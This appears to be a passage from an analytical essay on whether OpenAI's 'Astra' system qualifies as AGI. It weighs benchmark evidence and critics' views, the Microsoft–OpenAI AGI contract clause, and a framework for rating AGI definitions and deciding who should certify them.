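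Much of the relevant evidence doesn't exist. The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by originating something its designers can't explain through its design. The society also collected Astra's recent benchmark scores, which were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on extremely difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

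A few days after the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The society points out that a more capable internal model generated the proof, while Astra helped formalise and verify it. Astra therefore doesn't necessarily have every ability that OpenAI's systems have together.

The comparison also includes ten tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet. They agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Some tasks are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Three others require a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality scientific discovery.

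Only seven tasks don't require prize-quality work, so a system must complete at least one of the three that do to reach eight. Almost no human professional could pass, so failing the test shows very little about whether a system has reached human level. Passing would be excellent evidence of generality, because few people would call such a system narrow.

### The case for and against

Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by "corporate fiat". Forrester, a consultancy, agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but it thinks AGI has arrived anyway and that critics keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. It notes that Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues write the cognitive-profile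 definition, then appealed to the ten tasks instead.

Forrester has a point about the ten tasks, although Marcus made the bet before the definition he helped write appeared. It would be more useful to know how Astra does on that definition. GPT-5 scored 57%, well short of AGI, but that score doesn't show how Astra, released a year later, would do.

Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute in Sydney, told Information Age he is confident that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but how much such a failure matters depends on the definition of AGI. It would refute a claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. It might be irrelevant to the Charter's definition, because employers rarely pay for such trivial tasks.

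Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against, and concludes that Astra hasn't achieved AGI. But if no definition is adequate, nobody can establish that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument better supports withholding judgement.

Some older members of the field are also unimpressed. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His objection is sensible if AGI requires creativity, but a system that did everything Goertzel can do, and faster, would do well under a definition based on matching professionals. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would be more compact and wouldn't need to read the whole internet. His standard concerns how a system learned, which Chojecki's gates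 mostly don't test.

Agüera y Arcas accepts that AGI exists but thinks it arrived years ago. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to an open-ended range of other abilities. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it to brain damage may still be able to play chess. He argues that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. His argument doesn't support Huang's date, because in his view Astra is only a better AGI than its predecessors.

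Before Astra's release, Benjamin Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that the AI of the time met none of four prominent definitions. He listed several things that models did worse than almost all humans, including managing anything that took more than a couple of days, navigating visually, and dealing with people trying to scam them. Astra's score for operating a computer suggests that the gap in visual navigation has narrowed, but the other two need new tests.

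He also considers the reply that models are already intelligent enough and only lack the right software around them. He answers that if nobody has built that software, AGI doesn't exist yet. This seems correct for any definition based on results, because such a definition counts only what existing systems can do, even if the missing software could be built soon.

### Current systems against the full AGI gates

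No one seems to have run Chojecki's battery on any of these systems, so the table relies on related evidence. "Supports" means the evidence suggests the system would pass, which is much weaker than a measured score above the threshold.

| Gate | Public evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Professional parity | Against | In July, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 15.8% of projects |
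| Autonomy | Supports | AIDE² worked for eight days without human help |
| Planning | Not tested | Time horizons don't yet reach month-long projects |
| Memory | Not tested | GPT-5's zero for memory storage is out of date, and newer systems keep notes |
| Tool economy | Supports | Astra operates ordinary software, and ARC Prize saw it write its own tools |
| Self-revision | Not tested | AIDE² came close to the threshold, but without the required ablations |
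| Self-improvement coefficient | Not tested | Chojecki gives no minimum |
| Sociality | Not tested | The best controlled experiments used older models |
| World-model fidelity | Not tested | ARC-AGI-3 doesn't ask for probabilities |
| Economic throughput | Supports | GPT-5 was cheaper than experts on GDPval, even after checking |
| Maintenance closure | Not tested | This needs a week of interface changes without repairs |
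| Expansion closure | Not tested | Astra's new tools had no ablation test |

The three favourable entries come from three different systems, so they don't show that any one system would pass even those gates. Some entries are also debatable. For example, an evaluator who gave more weight to freelance projects than to GDPval might reject the cost entry.

The parity entry matters most because failing one gate is enough to rule out full AGI, and a system that fails most freelance projects isn't at professional parity in every family of tasks. The freelance results predate Astra, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in a single generation, so this entry could go out of date quickly. The claim that a current system is a full AGI would then be unresolved, because evaluators would still have eight gates to test.

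### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For several years, the question of whether OpenAI had achieved AGI also affected its contract with Microsoft. Aguilera Briones traces the arrangement through public reporting and the companies' announcements:

- Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly made the initial determination that it had reached AGI.
- In October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would now verify it.
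- In April 2026, they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

The reported threshold of $100 billion in profits belongs to the period before the panel.

Under the October terms, exclusive rights would end at AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want a late date. An independent panel is a sensible way to handle that conflict, but it would still have needed a definition of AGI.

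The public announcements don't explain why the companies changed the terms in 2026 or whether the panel still has a role. Aguilera Briones rightly declines to infer a motive, such as the AGI clause having proved unworkable. When Stratechery's interviewer said he thought AGI was finally out of the Microsoft agreement, Brockman didn't dispute it.

The change may have made it easier to speak loosely about AGI. If Brockman had announced the AGI era in November 2025, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether he was making a formal declaration. By September 2026, much less seemed to depend on whether such a statement was formal.

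The companies could also rewrite their contract when the clause no longer suited them. A government that copied a company's definition of AGI into its laws would have no say if the company later changed the definition.

### How DAF-AGI judges a definition

Aguilera Briones developed a framework called DAF-AGI, published in June 2026, for deciding whether a definition of AGI is fit to settle public disputes. It rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

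- Testability: whether competent evaluators could run a test and agree on the result.
- Breadth: whether the definition requires ability across different domains, which nobody can choose after seeing how a system performs.
- Autonomy: whether it states clearly if a system must act on its own. Either answer earns a high rating.
- Standard: whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with.
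- Stability: whether results remain comparable as the rules change.

Aguilera Briones rated one example from each of his five families of definitions. He didn't rate Chojecki's scale, so the rating in the last row comes from applying his rules to the November version.

| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
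| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Cognitive profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's skill learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| AAI-4 | Partial | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |

No definition rates highly on every criterion. The lowest-rated definition is beating humans at most cognitive tasks, which is also the easiest for a company to claim. The company can choose the tasks, and the people its system is compared with, after seeing the system's results.

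AAI-4 is rated high for autonomy because it sets a measured threshold for autonomy. Its other ratings are only partial because evaluators choose the task families, tasks and anchors. With a fixed, published test battery, it could plausibly also be rated high for testability and breadth.

Aguilera Briones refuses to combine the ratings into one score, since a total would hide where the definitions differ.

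Nobody has checked whether other raters would agree with him, so I trust the large differences, such as the one between the first row and the cognitive profile, more than the exact ratings.

### Who writes the definition and who certifies the result

The framework also includes an audit of who controls a definition. The audit covers who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, and who can change the rules. The answers aren't scored, because a self-interested author can still write a good definition.

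OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition of AGI and controls any revision. It could benefit from declaring AGI when raising money and from denying it when facing regulation. The Charter names nobody to certify that AGI has been reached and provides no appeal. ARC Prize does better because it is a nonprofit with disclosed incentives and a public competition, but it still controls the design of its tests.

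Huang's September claim is the weakest. He gave no definition of AGI, certified the result himself, offered no way to check it, and benefits if people believe him.

Aguilera Briones is particularly worried about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. He reports that nineteen Latin American countries receive about 1.12% of global AI investment but produce about 6.6% of the world's output. These countries can't easily write their own tests for everything, but a government with a few good analysts can still examine a foreign definition, document where it doesn't fit local needs, and refuse later revisions. He calls this capacity part of "definitional sovereignty".

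One objection is that shared definitions help countries compare results and save small states money. He agrees, and asks only that states be able to challenge the definitions they share. He also discloses that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his ideas, the same kind of disclosure he asks of everyone else in his audit.

### Who would certify AAI-4

Chojecki alone wrote the November gates and changed them in December. But under his proposal, whoever runs the battery has much of the power, and his procedure doesn't prevent the company that built the system from running it.

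The anchors matter most here because a weaker expert team raises a system's score. A company could recruit a mediocre team and pass its own system, while a regulator with a better team could fail the same system, even if both followed Chojecki's instructions and reported their results honestly.

His requirement to publish the anchors and κ* in advance doesn't help much if a company can test its system privately first, because the company will know which values would let the system pass. Outsiders could use the logs and random seeds to recompute the scores, but not to tell whether the expert team was mediocre.

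The best remedy is to separate the roles. One organisation should choose the tasks, recruit the professionals and set the anchors, without access to the company's private results. Another should run the tests on a frozen copy of the system. A company that thinks a task is faulty should be able to appeal, as OpenAI in effect did over the harness. The organisation that hears the appeal should publish its answer, along with the results under both the old and new rules.

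Independent evaluators wouldn't be completely neutral. An organisation that sells AGI audits might want to keep its customers, and a panel of accountants might set a high standard for accounting. Publishing who paid and who chose each anchor would at least let others judge how much this matters. The company could still pay for the tests, as people pay to sit professional exams that they don't write or mark.
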